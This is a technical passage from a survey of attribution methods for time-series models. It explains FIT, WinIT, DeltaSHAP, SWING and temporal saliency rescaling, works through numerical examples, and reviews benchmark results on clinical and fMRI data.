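$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1}, x_{t,S})\big)$$

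KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are the same. The first term is the distance between the new prediction and the previous one. The second is the distance that remains if the only new reading the model receives is the one from $S$.

The second term is harder to compute because the classifier needs a value in every channel. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore train a second network, the generator, to predict the next readings from the past ones. It needs no labels and models the correlations between channels. FIT keeps the real reading from $S$ and draws plausible values for the other channels from the generator, given the past and that reading. It then runs the classifier on each completed version and averages the predictions.

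For a numerical example, take a patient whose risk goes from 0.2 to 0.6 as soon as the blood pressure falls. With natural logarithms, the first term is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 0.38$$

To score blood pressure, FIT keeps the new pressure and generates the other channels four times. If the classifier returns risks of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.5. The distance from 0.6 to 0.5 is 0.02, so blood pressure scores 0.38 − 0.02 = 0.36. If the new heart rate alone leaves the risk at 0.2, heart rate scores 0. If the new temperature alone lowers the risk to 0.1, the distance is 0.75 and temperature scores 0.38 − 0.75 = −0.37.

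The negative score means that, given the temperature alone, the model's prediction would have moved further from its final value. It does not mean that the temperature protects the patient. If the risk had instead fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, a reading that explained the whole fall would score +0.33. The sign of a FIT score therefore does not show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk.

FIT fails for the patient in the table, whose risk rises late. At hour 17 the prediction doesn't change, so the first term is zero and the blood pressure cannot get a positive score. Suppose the model always raises the risk three hours after a sharp fall, whatever happens in between. At hour 20 the first term is 0.38. The risk would be 0.6 with any set of new readings, so the second term is zero for every channel and each one gets the full 0.38, including channels the model never uses. Tonekaboni and colleagues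 acknowledge that FIT covers only immediate effects and suggest that extending it would need a generator that covers several steps.

### WinIT: effects on later predictions

*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) introduces such an extension, Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT). It measures how a reading at step $a$ affects the prediction at a later step $b$.

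Removing the reading at step $a$ alone is not enough. If the pressure at hour 17 disappears from the record, the low values at hours 18, 19 and 20 still reveal that it fell. WinIT therefore removes a channel over a whole interval, from $a$ to $b$, and lets a generator fill the gap from the readings before it. The effect of the removal is

$$i(S)_a^b = \big\lVert\, p(y_b \mid X_{1:b}) - p(y_b \mid X_{1:b} \text{ without } S \text{ from } a \text{ to } b) \,\big\rVert_1$$

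where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. WinIT then repeats the removal with an interval that starts one step later and takes the difference:

$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

When $a = b$ there is no shorter interval, so the score is simply $i(S)_a^a$.

For the patient in the table, the predicted risk of death at hour 20 is 0.6. If WinIT removes the pressure from hour 17 onwards, the generator's input contains only normal values, so it fills in more of them and the risk drops to 0.2. The probabilities of death and survival each change by 0.4, which gives an effect of 0.8. If the removal starts at hour 18, the input already includes the fall, so the generator continues with low values. The risk stays at 0.6 and the effect is 0. Hour 17 therefore gets a score of 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. Hour 16 gets 0 because starting the removal one hour earlier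 adds nothing to the effect. Hours 18 to 20 also get 0.

To get one score per cell, WinIT averages over a window of $N$ predictions:

$$I(S,a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{b=a}^{a+N-1} I(S,a,b)$$

If the window is ten hours and the risk stays at 0.6 until hour 26, the pressure at hour 17 has no effect on the first three predictions and an effect of 0.8 on each of the next seven, so its average effect is 0.56. Only the ten separate values show the three-hour delay, because a constant effect of 0.56 from hour 17 would give the same average.

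The generator also affects which time step gets the score. Suppose the model averages the last four pressures, so its output at hour 20 depends equally on hours 17 to 20. WinIT still gives the whole score to hour 17, because the generator could predict the later low values from the first one. The score correctly identifies when the low pressure first appeared, but it poorly describes which cells the model used.

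### Planted spikes and hospital records

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulated series, where they knew which cells mattered. In the simplest, called Spike, three channels have random spikes, and the label switches to 1 at the first spike in one particular channel. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every important cell ranks above all the others. FIT scored 0.87 and integrated gradients 0.67. A version of occlusion that replaces a cell with values sampled from the data did better than both, at 0.93.

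FIT had a clearer lead on State, a harder dataset in which a hidden state determines which channel drives the label. FIT's AUPRC was 0.17, while every other method scored below 0.05. But the researchers marked only the moment when the state changed as important, and FIT was built to find changes. Gradient-based methods found the right channel and kept highlighting it for as long as the state lasted, which counted as an error. Yet the label at each step did depend on that channel's current value, so those maps reasonably showed what the label depended on.

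The clinical data came from MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. One model predicted death within 48 hours from 8 vital signs and 20 laboratory measurements. The researchers removed the 50 readings each method ranked highest in each patient's record and measured how far the model's AUROC fell (an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It fell by 0.133 with FIT's ranking and by 0.095 with the next best. They ran this test on patients whose risk changed sharply, which again suits a method that looks for changes. On a second model, which predicted treatments such as ventilation, FIT's ranking caused a drop of only 0.050, less than most of the other methods.

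Leung and colleagues then made a small change to the Spike data, so that the label switched two steps after the spike. The AUPRC scores on the two versions were:

| Method | Spike | Delayed Spike |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Occlusion with sampled values | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |

FIT's collapse follows from its formula. The delay hardly affected DeepLIFT, which works backwards through the network like LRP but compares each neuron's activation with its value for a baseline input. A method therefore doesn't need a window of later predictions to find delayed evidence, at least when the evidence is a single spike.

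WinIT needs a window long enough to cover the delay. Its score on Delayed Spike rose sharply once the window reached three steps (the current step and the two before it). In hospital data, nobody knows the delay in advance. Leung and colleagues found that results on MIMIC-III improved with longer windows and then levelled off, so the exact choice mattered little there, although computing time grows in proportion to window length.

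In the mortality task, removing the 50 readings WinIT ranked highest lowered the model's AUROC by 0.099, compared with 0.073 for FIT and 0.020 for integrated gradients. This test overwrote each chosen reading and all later readings in the same channel, which favours methods that pick early readings. WinIT also came first with two less drastic ways of overwriting, but the other methods changed order.

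### Explaining changes in live monitoring

*DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) criticises FIT and WinIT from the point of view of hospital staff. It points out that both methods measure the size of an effect but not whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. It also notes that earlier tests usually used one prediction per patient, although the methods were meant for predictions that update continually.

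DeltaSHAP uses Shapley values to divide a change in the prediction among the newest readings. The change is the difference between the prediction with those readings and the prediction when they are missing and the previous values carry over. Each reading gets a signed share, and the shares add up to the difference. Using only one hour's readings makes DeltaSHAP fast, but it also means that DeltaSHAP cannot explain a delayed effect. In the delayed model described above, the risk at hour 20 is 0.6 with or without the newest readings, so there is no difference to divide, even though the risk has just risen by 0.4.

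In a later paper, *Delta-XAI*, the same team (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) dealt with older readings. They give the example of a patient whose estimated risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. An ordinary relevance map for the last prediction mostly highlights the reasons for the high risk, but the doctor wants to know what caused the improvement.

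Many monitoring models read a sliding window of the last $W$ hours, so the prediction can change for several reasons. If $R^{(b)}$ is the relevance map for the prediction at hour $b$, and the scores come from a linear and complete method with a fixed baseline, then

$$S_b - S_{b-1} = \underbrace{\sum_i R^{(b)}_{b,i}}_{\text{newest hour}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=b-W+1}^{b-1} \sum_i \big(R^{(b)}_{t,i} - R^{(b-1)}_{t,i}\big)}_{\text{hours in both windows}} - \underbrace{\sum_i R^{(b-1)}_{b-W,i}}_{\text{hour that dropped out}}$$

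The middle term is the delayed effect, because it covers old readings that now count for more or less than they did an hour ago. For the patient in the table, the rise of 0.4 might consist of 0.02 from the newest hour and 0.41 from older hours, minus 0.03 for an hour that had been raising the risk and has now left the window. Because of this last term, a patient's risk can change when an old reading drops out, even if the new readings are all normal.

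Kim and colleagues also propose SWING, a version of integrated gradients that moves through the patient's own earlier windows instead of starting from a baseline of zeros. They compared it with 14 other methods on MIMIC-III, where the task was to predict whether a patient would die within 24 hours.

FIT and WinIT appear in the tests of both DeltaSHAP and SWING, with very different results. The scores in the table measure how much the output changes as the top-ranked cells are removed one at a time, so higher is better. The DeltaSHAP test removed only readings from the newest hour. The SWING test removed 50 cells from anywhere in the window and measured the effect on the change between two predictions.

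| Method | Newest hour only | Whole window |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 12.60 | 2.70 |
| WinIT | 10.06 | 12.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.46 | 9.10 |
| The team's new method | 22.59 (DeltaSHAP) | 16.23 (SWING) |

WinIT ranks below FIT when only the newest hour counts and far above it when older hours count too. Neither column shows which method is better in general. DeltaSHAP's test also favoured it somewhat, because both replace removed readings by carrying the previous value forward.

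An independent test of SWING was less favourable. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) used its own implementation of SWING to explain alerts about temperature and power in a simulated data centre. When the researchers altered the inputs for 50 temperature predictions and measured the change between adjacent predictions, SWING was not clearly better than the other four methods. The test was small, and they did not show that their version gives the same numbers as the original.

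They were mainly interested in how much computation the explanations require, since a live monitor has to explain a new change every few seconds. Their system computes a new map only when the score departs from its recent average, when the inputs drift, or when the last map is too old. It did so at about 8% of steps for temperature and 5% for power. At other steps, the screen shows the previous map, labelled as old. The label matters because an old map explains an earlier change and may be unrelated to the current one.

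Other methods treat time more explicitly. *DynSurvX* (2026) explains survival predictions that update as new data arrive. It first gives each measurement's whole history a Shapley value, then divides the history into intervals and scores those, because the overall value doesn't show when the measurement mattered. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) scores every input cell by how much it reduces the error at each future step of a forecast. An analyst can then see both when a reading occurred and how its influence changes over the forecast, which can't be seen in WinIT's average.

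A model can respond to when a reading was taken as well as to its value. A low blood pressure may affect the prediction more late in a hospital stay than on the first day. *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction* describes a method that gives separate scores to the content of a measurement and to its position in the record. A method that gives each cell only one score combines the two.

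### Redundant and joint evidence

The question of what an output depends on can have several answers when the evidence occurs at two moments. Suppose a recording has the value 1 at steps 10 and 40 and 0 everywhere else, and the baseline is 0. If one model outputs $\max(x_{10}, x_{40})$ and another outputs the product $x_{10} \cdot x_{40}$, either moment is enough for the first, but both are required for the second. Both models output 1 for this recording and 0 for the baseline.

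With occlusion, removing either step 10 or step 40 from the maximum changes nothing because the other is still there, so the scores are (0, 0). Removing either step from the product reduces the output to 0, so the scores are (1, 1).

Shapley values here average over only two orders. With the maximum, the step that enters first gets 1 and the other gets 0. With the product, the step that enters first gets 0 and the other gets 1. The Shapley values are therefore (½, ½) in both cases.

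One can also start from the baseline and add a single step, or treat the model as a monitor and watch its output as the recording unfolds:

| Score for steps 10 and 40 | Maximum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one step (occlusion) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Add one step to the baseline | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Change in the running output | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

In the last row, the maximum reaches 1 at step 10 and stays there, while the product reaches 1 only at step 40. WinIT's subtraction rule gives the same pattern for the output at step 40, provided the window is long enough and the generator always fills in zeros. With the maximum, removing steps 10 to 40 changes the output by 1, but removing steps 11 to 40 changes nothing, so step 10 gets all the credit. With the product, both removals change the output by 1, so the difference for step 10 is 0 and step 40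 gets the credit.

A zero from occlusion therefore means that removing that step alone doesn't change the model's output, though the model may still use the step. When a signal lasts, such as blood pressure that stays low for hours, each hour can look unimportant because occlusion removes it while keeping the others. When the model needs evidence from several steps together, occlusion instead double counts their effect, as in the earlier example with the smaller of two cells.

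Shapley values always add up to the right total, but they cannot show whether one step would have been enough. Zhao and colleagues write the quantity they explain, the negative squared error of a forecast, as a sum of terms for single cells, pairs and larger groups. Expanding the outputs of the two toy models in the same way makes the reason clear. When there are only two cells, each one's Shapley value is its own term plus half of the pair's term:

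$$\text{maximum: } 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{product: } 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The pair's interaction term is negative for redundant evidence and positive for joint evidence, but the Shapley value combines it with the other terms in a single score. *ISeeU* (2019), an early model for predicting deaths in intensive care, used Shapley values because they account for interactions in a way that occlusion cannot. They do, but a doctor who sees two scores of ½ still can't tell whether the evidence was redundant or joint.

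Shapley values have a practical advantage when inputs are redundant. Zhao and colleagues trained forecasting models on weather, electrical transformer and exchange-rate data, then deleted input cells in order of importance. Ranking cells by Shapley value identified damaging deletions more reliably than ranking them by scores from changing one cell at a time. They report this for deletions that replace a cell with its average, and they compute the scores with the same replacement, so the advantage may be smaller with other replacements.

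A stricter definition of dependence doesn't solve the problem. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* proposes that a cell should score zero if it adds no information about the output once the other cells are known. In one of its examples, the second value is an exact multiple of the first, and the paper concludes that the first should score zero. But the first value also determines the second, so by the same rule the second should score zero. The output would then depend on neither value, which is the same (0, 0) result that occlusion gives.

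Removing a step and adding it to the baseline together distinguish the two toy models. The maximum gives 0 for removal and 1 for addition, while the product gives 1 and 0. An analyst who suspects two particular moments can run both tests with little computation. Testing every pair takes far more, because a single fMRI recording with 15,480 cells has about 120 million pairs.

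## Why standard methods misplace importance in time

Even after an analyst has defined "important at step 12", an attribution map can highlight the wrong place. In 2019, Ismail and colleagues found that saliency in an LSTM concentrates at the end of a recording, even when the evidence is earlier. A year later, in their benchmark of attribution methods, they found that maps for several kinds of network often identify the right time step but highlight nearly every channel in it.

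### How saliency fades in an LSTM

The gradient for an early cell has to pass back through every later step. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

where $h_k = o_k \odot \tanh(c_k)$ is the LSTM's output at step $k$, $c_k$ its memory and $o_k$ another gate, the output gate. Only the product in the middle gets longer as $t$ gets earlier.

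Ismail and colleagues expand each factor of that product. Several of its terms contain the weights through which the previous output affects the gates and the new content, and these terms die out over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1. What remains is

$$\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}} \approx o_k \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_k)\big) \odot f_k$$

This overstates the fading somewhat, because it applies the output gate and the slope of the tanh function at every step. The memory passes from one step to the next without going through either. Following the memory instead gives

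$$\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial c_t} \approx \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k$$

and the other two factors come in once, at the last step. Either way, the forget gate $f_k$ multiplies the gradient again and again. If it stays at 0.9, then 60 steps leave $0.9^{60}$, or about 0.002 of the original gradient. At 0.99 they leave 0.55, so the rate of fading depends heavily on what the network has learned.

The forget gate shrinks the memory as well as the gradient, so a map that fades at early steps may correctly show that the network retains little from them. A much simplified network helps to test whether it does. Suppose that at each step the network keeps 90% of its running total and adds the sum of all its channels, then assigns the class by the sign of the final total. Each recording has 100 channels and 100 steps of random noise with a variance of 1. During one interval, every channel is raised by 1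 in one class and lowered by 1 in the other.

The gradient for a cell $k$ steps before the end is $0.9^k$, wherever the interval lies. If the interval covers steps 31 to 70, none of its cells has a gradient above 0.05, while every cell in the last step has a gradient of 1. Yet the network gets about 97% of such recordings right, because 4,000 small contributions in the same direction usually outweigh the late noise, which largely cancels out. Accuracy is 51% when the interval is in the first 30 steps and practically 100% when it is in the last 30.

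The gradient map correctly shows where this network is sensitive, but the analyst wanted to know where the evidence was. Multiplying the gradient by the input still doesn't show this in individual cells, because late noise also raises and lowers the total. Adding up the signed contributions over longer intervals usually shows it. The middle interval contributes about 42 to the total, while the noise in the last 30 steps adds up to a random number with a standard deviation of 23.

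### Input-cell attention and the box datasets

Ismail and colleagues propose to shorten the gradient's path by changing the network. In *input-cell attention*, the LSTM no longer receives only the current values at step $t$. It receives a summary of everything recorded so far:

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_{1:t}^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_{1:t}$$

Each of the $r$ rows of $A_t$ holds weights that add up to 1 over the steps up to $t$, so each row of $M_t$ is a weighted average of past and present inputs. In the experiments, the researchers averaged the rows of $M_t$ into one, which keeps the LSTM's input at one number per channel. The last step then has a direct link to step 1. Attention has to be present at every step, because when only the last ten steps had it, saliency reached further back than in a plain LSTM but still vanished.

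They tested the idea on data much like the example above, with 100 channels and 100 time steps of noise and a box of ones added to or subtracted from known cells. Each table entry gives the classifier's accuracy, then how well its saliency map matched the data.

| Model | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
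| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

On the early box, the plain LSTM did little better than guessing. It had not learned to use the box, so a map that leaves the box empty describes that model correctly. The middle box is clearer evidence that a map can misplace importance, because the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time and could only have got the answer from steps 30 to 70, yet its map still missed them. The LSTM's accuracies on the three boxes are also close to the simplified network's 51%, 97% and 100%, which suggests that simple forgetting explains much of the pattern.

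That explanation doesn't fit the row for max pooling. That network takes the highest value each hidden unit reached at any step, so early content has a short path to the output. It classified 99.9% of the early boxes correctly, but its map was nearly as empty as the LSTM's, and just as empty when the box came late. One possible reason is saturation. When a network's prediction is already very confident, small changes to the input barely affect it, and the gradients may be tiny everywhere.

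The match for input-cell attention is the best in the table but still low. Part of the reason is the measure, a weighted Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{\sum_{t,i} \min(|x_{t,i}|, R_{t,i})}{\sum_{t,i} \max(|x_{t,i}|, R_{t,i})}$$

The first measure compares the map with the size of the input values, including noise, so a map that marked only the box could not reach 1. A second measure avoids this by comparing the map with a reference that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The total difference, divided by the size of the box, is 0 for a perfect map and 1 for a blank one. The plain LSTM scored between 0.985 and 1.006 on the three datasets, and input-cell attention scored between 0.891 and 0.914. Input-cell attention was therefore about a tenth of the way from a blank map to a perfect one, although this measure also gives a worse score to a map whose values have the right pattern but the wrong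 scale.

A more basic reservation is that input-cell attention changes the model as well as the map. A neuroscientist who wants to know which brain activity separates two tasks can reasonably switch to a network that is easier to explain, but this doesn't help a hospital that has to explain an LSTM already in use, because the new map describes a different network. The new network may also be worse at the task. When the box moved from sample to sample, input-cell attention was 77.6% accurate, while ordinary self-attention, which weights the LSTM's outputs instead of its inputs, stayed at 100%.

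The same reservation applies to a later remedy that keeps the architecture. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, change how the network learns. At each training step they replace the cells with the smallest gradients by random values, giving an altered input $\tilde{X}$, and minimise

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(X) \,\|\, f(\tilde{X})\big)$$

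where $f$ is the vector of class probabilities. The second term penalises the network if its output depends on cells that its own gradients mark as unimportant. They report that this reduces the fading in LSTMs and improves the precision and recall of saliency maps for time series. It makes training slower: on a set of small photographs, one pass through the data took about 75 seconds instead of 24.

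### A rest period as a negative control

Ismail and colleagues trained the LSTM to distinguish brain recordings of card guessing from those of the object task. Its saliency appeared only in the last few time steps, while the map from input-cell attention covered the whole recording. Nobody knows which features at which time steps hold the evidence in these recordings, so the comparison can't show which map is right.

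They therefore built a second test around a stretch of recording that should contain no evidence. The brain scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection, with 566 volunteers for training and 183 for testing. Volunteers did a card-guessing task and a memory task, in which they said whether a picture matched the one shown two pictures earlier. Each sample had 38 steps from a task followed by 10 steps of rest. Classifiers trained on the rest steps alone did no better than chance, even though those steps could have kept a trace of the task because blood oxygen lags behind brain activity by several seconds.

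The rest steps make up 21% of each sample but contained more than 70% of the cells that the LSTM's saliency ranked in the top tenth. With input-cell attention, the top cells came mostly from the task.

The researchers then removed cells and measured the drop in accuracy:

| Cells removed | Model tested | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by the LSTM's map | LSTM | 2% |
| Top 10% by the attention model's map | Attention model | 9.5% |
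| Cells the attention model's map marked as salient | LSTM | 6% |

The difference between 2% and 9.5% is hard to interpret because it compares two networks, and the second might be more fragile. The last row is better evidence. Removing the cells selected using another model's saliency map reduced the plain LSTM's accuracy three times as much as removing those selected using its own map. So the plain LSTM did use the task period, and its saliency map missed much of what it used.

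The network may still have been sensitive to the rest steps, as the simplified network was to late noise. The 2% drop in accuracy shows only that those steps contained little of the evidence. The size of the drop also depends on what replaces the removed cells, a problem for every test of this kind.

### Other methods on the same kind of network

These experiments used only the plain gradient, which Ismail and colleagues chose to represent the more complex gradient-based methods. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) gives reason to doubt that the plain gradient can represent them.

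They trained LSTMs on arithmetic with a known answer. Each sequence had two channels. The first was zero except at two random steps, where it held the numbers to add or subtract, and the second held irrelevant numbers at all the other steps. For each task they trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, until the predictions were almost exact. They then measured how much of the total relevance fell on the two steps that mattered:

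| Method | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 99.68% | 98.3% |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 99.95% | 99.3% |
| LRP, relevance shared with the gate | 18.14% | 15.0% |
| Occlusion | 99.82% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.92% | 49.4% |

Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, splits the network's internal state into the part due to a chosen stretch of input and the part due to everything else. The plain gradient is missing from the table because it did poorly.

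Subtraction is harder to explain because the network must store which number came first. Occlusion removes one of the two numbers, and the networks had not been trained on sequences with only one, so their outputs became unreliable. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because it treats the gates as roughly linear, which is inaccurate when they are fully open or shut.

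The version of LRP that works uses the rule for gates described earlier. Suppose the memory holds 2, the forget gate is 0.9 and the new content adds 0.2, so the new memory is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. LRP sends 90% of the relevance to the old memory and 10% to the new content, in proportion to what each supplied. If the network then reads out the memory through a tanh function, LRP passes the relevance through unchanged, whereas the gradient shrinks to 7% of its value because tanh is nearly flat at 2. Saturation therefore doesn't reduce the relevance LRP assigns to earlier steps. Real forgetting does, as it should, because a step whose content the network has lost did not contribute.

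Arras and colleagues also ran a similar word-deletion test on film reviews. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and the best version of occlusion scores 100, this version of LRP scored 97, gradient times input scored 66 and the squared gradient scored 35. Occlusion has an advantage because it computes its scores in nearly the same way as the test.

So recurrence alone does not force relevance towards the end of a sequence. But the arithmetic sequences in the test had only 13 or 14 steps, over which even a forget gate of 0.9 would keep a quarter of the signal. To be so accurate, the networks must also have learned to store the first number almost without loss. We can infer little from these results about an LSTM that reads 43 steps of noisy brain activity and may forget part of it.

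### The right step and nearly every channel

Ismail and colleagues used a benchmark to test whether these problems extend beyond the LSTM and the plain gradient. Its 70 synthetic datasets, each with 50 channels and 50 time steps, combine seven random background processes, from pure noise to autocorrelated and periodic series, with ten layouts of informative cells. In most layouts, a constant added to or subtracted from known cells marks the class. In some, the marked cells form a large or small box, either fixed or moving. In "Rare Time", most channels are informative for a short period, and in "Rare Feature", a few channels are informative for most of the recording. In two layouts, the class depends on the position of the marked cells and not on their values.

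The researchers trained an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, and reported results only for models with accuracy above 95%. This avoids the problem with the early box, where the model had learned almost nothing. They applied ten attribution methods and a random ranking.

To score a map, they take the highest-ranked cells that together hold a given share of the total relevance and replace them with fresh background noise. This keeps the altered series similar to the training data, which is only possible because the data are synthetic. They also compute a weighted precision and recall:

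$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{TP} R}{\sum_{TP} R + \sum_{FP} R} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{TP} R}{\sum_{TP} R + \sum_{FN} R}$$

Here $TP$ are the informative cells selected, $FP$ the uninformative cells selected, and $FN$ the informative cells not selected. They repeat this for different shares of relevance and report the areas under the resulting curves.

The weighting inflates recall, so precision is the more trustworthy measure. If a map gives one of ten informative cells a score of 0.9 and the other nine 0.01 each, and the selection takes only the first, ordinary recall is 0.1. Weighted recall is 0.9 / 0.99, or 0.91, because the missed cells have so little weight.

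Most combinations of network and method did badly, and the network mattered more than the method. For the LSTM, removing the top-ranked cells lowered accuracy hardly more than removing random ones, whichever method ranked them. For the other networks, the maps identified the informative time steps fairly well but gave nearly all channels within those steps high scores, whatever values the channels had, so recall across channels was very high and precision very low. The methods that produced the steepest falls in accuracy often had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not prove that a map was good.

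The fault seems to come from the way networks for time series read their input. When Ismail and colleagues gave the same data to an ordinary convolutional network, as if each series were an image, the maps did separate informative channels from the rest. They also tested a temporal convolutional network on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Its maps were clear when it read each digit as one channel with 784 steps, but harder to interpret when it read two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28 steps. They do not recommend treating every series as an image, because this often lowers accuracy, and they do not establish the mathematical cause of the fault.

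Simple algebra may be part of the answer. Many of these networks begin by combining all the channels of a time step with one weight matrix $W$. The gradient for that step is then

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t} = W^\top \delta_t$$

where $\delta_t$ holds the gradients of the combined values. If the layer has just one unit, $\delta_t$ is a single number that multiplies every channel of the step. With channel weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, a $\delta_t$ of 2 at step 12 and 0.1 at step 30 gives gradients of 1.6, 1.0 and 1.2 at step 12 and 0.08, 0.05 and 0.06 at step 30. All three channels light up at step 12, even if only the first contained any evidence then. A layer with more units can separate the channels better, but nothing in ordinary training forces the weights of uninformative channels to zero. A network can tolerate some noise and still classify correctly.

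### Temporal saliency rescaling

If maps find the right steps but not the right channels, it makes sense to score the two separately. This is the idea of *temporal saliency rescaling* (TSR), which Ismail and colleagues propose as an addition to any existing attribution method. The first pass masks one whole time step and measures how much the entire relevance map changes:

$$\Delta^{\text{time}}_t = \sum_{s,j} \big| R_{s,j}(X) - R_{s,j}(X \text{ without step } t) \big|$$

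The second pass covers only the steps whose score exceeds a threshold. It masks each channel at such a step and measures the change in the map in the same way, which gives $\Delta^{\text{channel}}_{t,i}$. The final score is the product:

$$R^{\text{TSR}}_{t,i} = \Delta^{\text{time}}_t \times \Delta^{\text{channel}}_{t,i}$$

According to the written description, the second pass masks a single cell, channel $i$ at time $t$, but in the algorithm's notation it masks channel $i$ at every step. Suppose channel A matters only at step 10 and channel B only at step 40, to the same degree. If the second pass masks whole channels, A and B get equal channel scores and the two steps get equal time scores, so the product is the same for all four combinations of channel and step. The map would then wrongly mark A at step 40 and B at step 10. Masking single cells avoids this error.

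It also requires many more computations. For an fMRI recording with 43 steps and 360 channels, scoring every cell takes 15,523 additional relevance maps. If only four steps pass the threshold, the number drops to 1,483. Ismail and colleagues also offer a faster variant that masks each step and each channel once. It needs 403 additional maps, but it has the weakness shown in the example with A and B.

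For the temporal convolutional network, TSR improved the plain gradient on both datasets in the main comparison:

| | Middle Box, precision | Middle Box, recall | Moving Box, precision | Moving Box, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

These figures are areas under curves, not precision in the everyday sense. Even so, the improved figures are modest, given that more than 35% of all cells were informative in the standard version of these datasets. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. TSR did little to improve it, probably because the noise changes the map each time.

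The reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, had similar doubts. They liked the benchmark, which is compared to a "unit test" in the published review. But they disagreed about whether TSR was new, whether it was useful for time series and whether the experiments showed that it was. They also worried that much of the data resembled images and that results on synthetic series might not carry over to real ones. The review includes a request for ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time, to show what TSR adds.

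A later method comes close to providing one. Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, keep the product of a time score and a cell score but compare the model's outputs instead of its relevance maps:

$$R_{t,i} = \big\lVert f(X) - f(X \text{ without step } t) \big\rVert_1 \times \big\lVert f(X) - f(X \text{ without cell } (t,i)) \big\rVert_1$$

This is 32 to 367 times faster than TSR because it doesn't need a new map after every masking. The second factor is ordinary occlusion of single cells, called feature ablation, so comparing WinTSR with feature ablation shows what the time score adds.

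They tested both on forecasts of electricity use and road traffic and on MIMIC-III predictions of death in hospital. The five models included iTransformer, a transformer for time series, and CALF, a forecaster built on a language model. WinTSR had the best average rank on all three datasets, and feature ablation had the second best. For iTransformer, masking the top-ranked cells changed the electricity forecast by 12.7 with WinTSR and 10.7 with feature ablation. On the hospital data, the figures were 0.48 and 0.46. The time score seems to help, but most of the performance comes from plain occlusion.

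Since these are real datasets without known answers, the test can show that masking the chosen cells affects the output, but not that WinTSR marks the right channels within a step, which is the problem TSR was designed to solve.

Both methods also inherit occlusion's weakness with persistent signals. If blood pressure stays low for hours, every hour can get a low time score, and the product lowers the cell scores further. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) objects that TSR still produces a flat map, which scores each cell separately and does not group cells into events.

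### State-space models, transformers and foundation models

The fading is not peculiar to LSTMs. A state-space model updates its internal state by a rule much like the LSTM's:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t(x_t)$$

The entries of $A_t$ lie between 0 and 1, so $A_t$ plays the part of the forget gate. In Mamba, the best-known model of this type, it depends on the current input, as a gate does. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that the derivative of the output at step $t$ with respect to the input at an earlier step $s$ decays at least exponentially:

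$$\left| \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s} \right| = O\big(e^{-\kappa (t-s)}\big)$$

The rate $\kappa$ depends on the largest entry of $A_t$. If that entry is very close to 1, the decay can be slow. For example, a value of 0.999 still leaves 37% of the influence after 1,000 steps. But in the Mamba models tested, influence did fall exponentially with distance, both before and during training.

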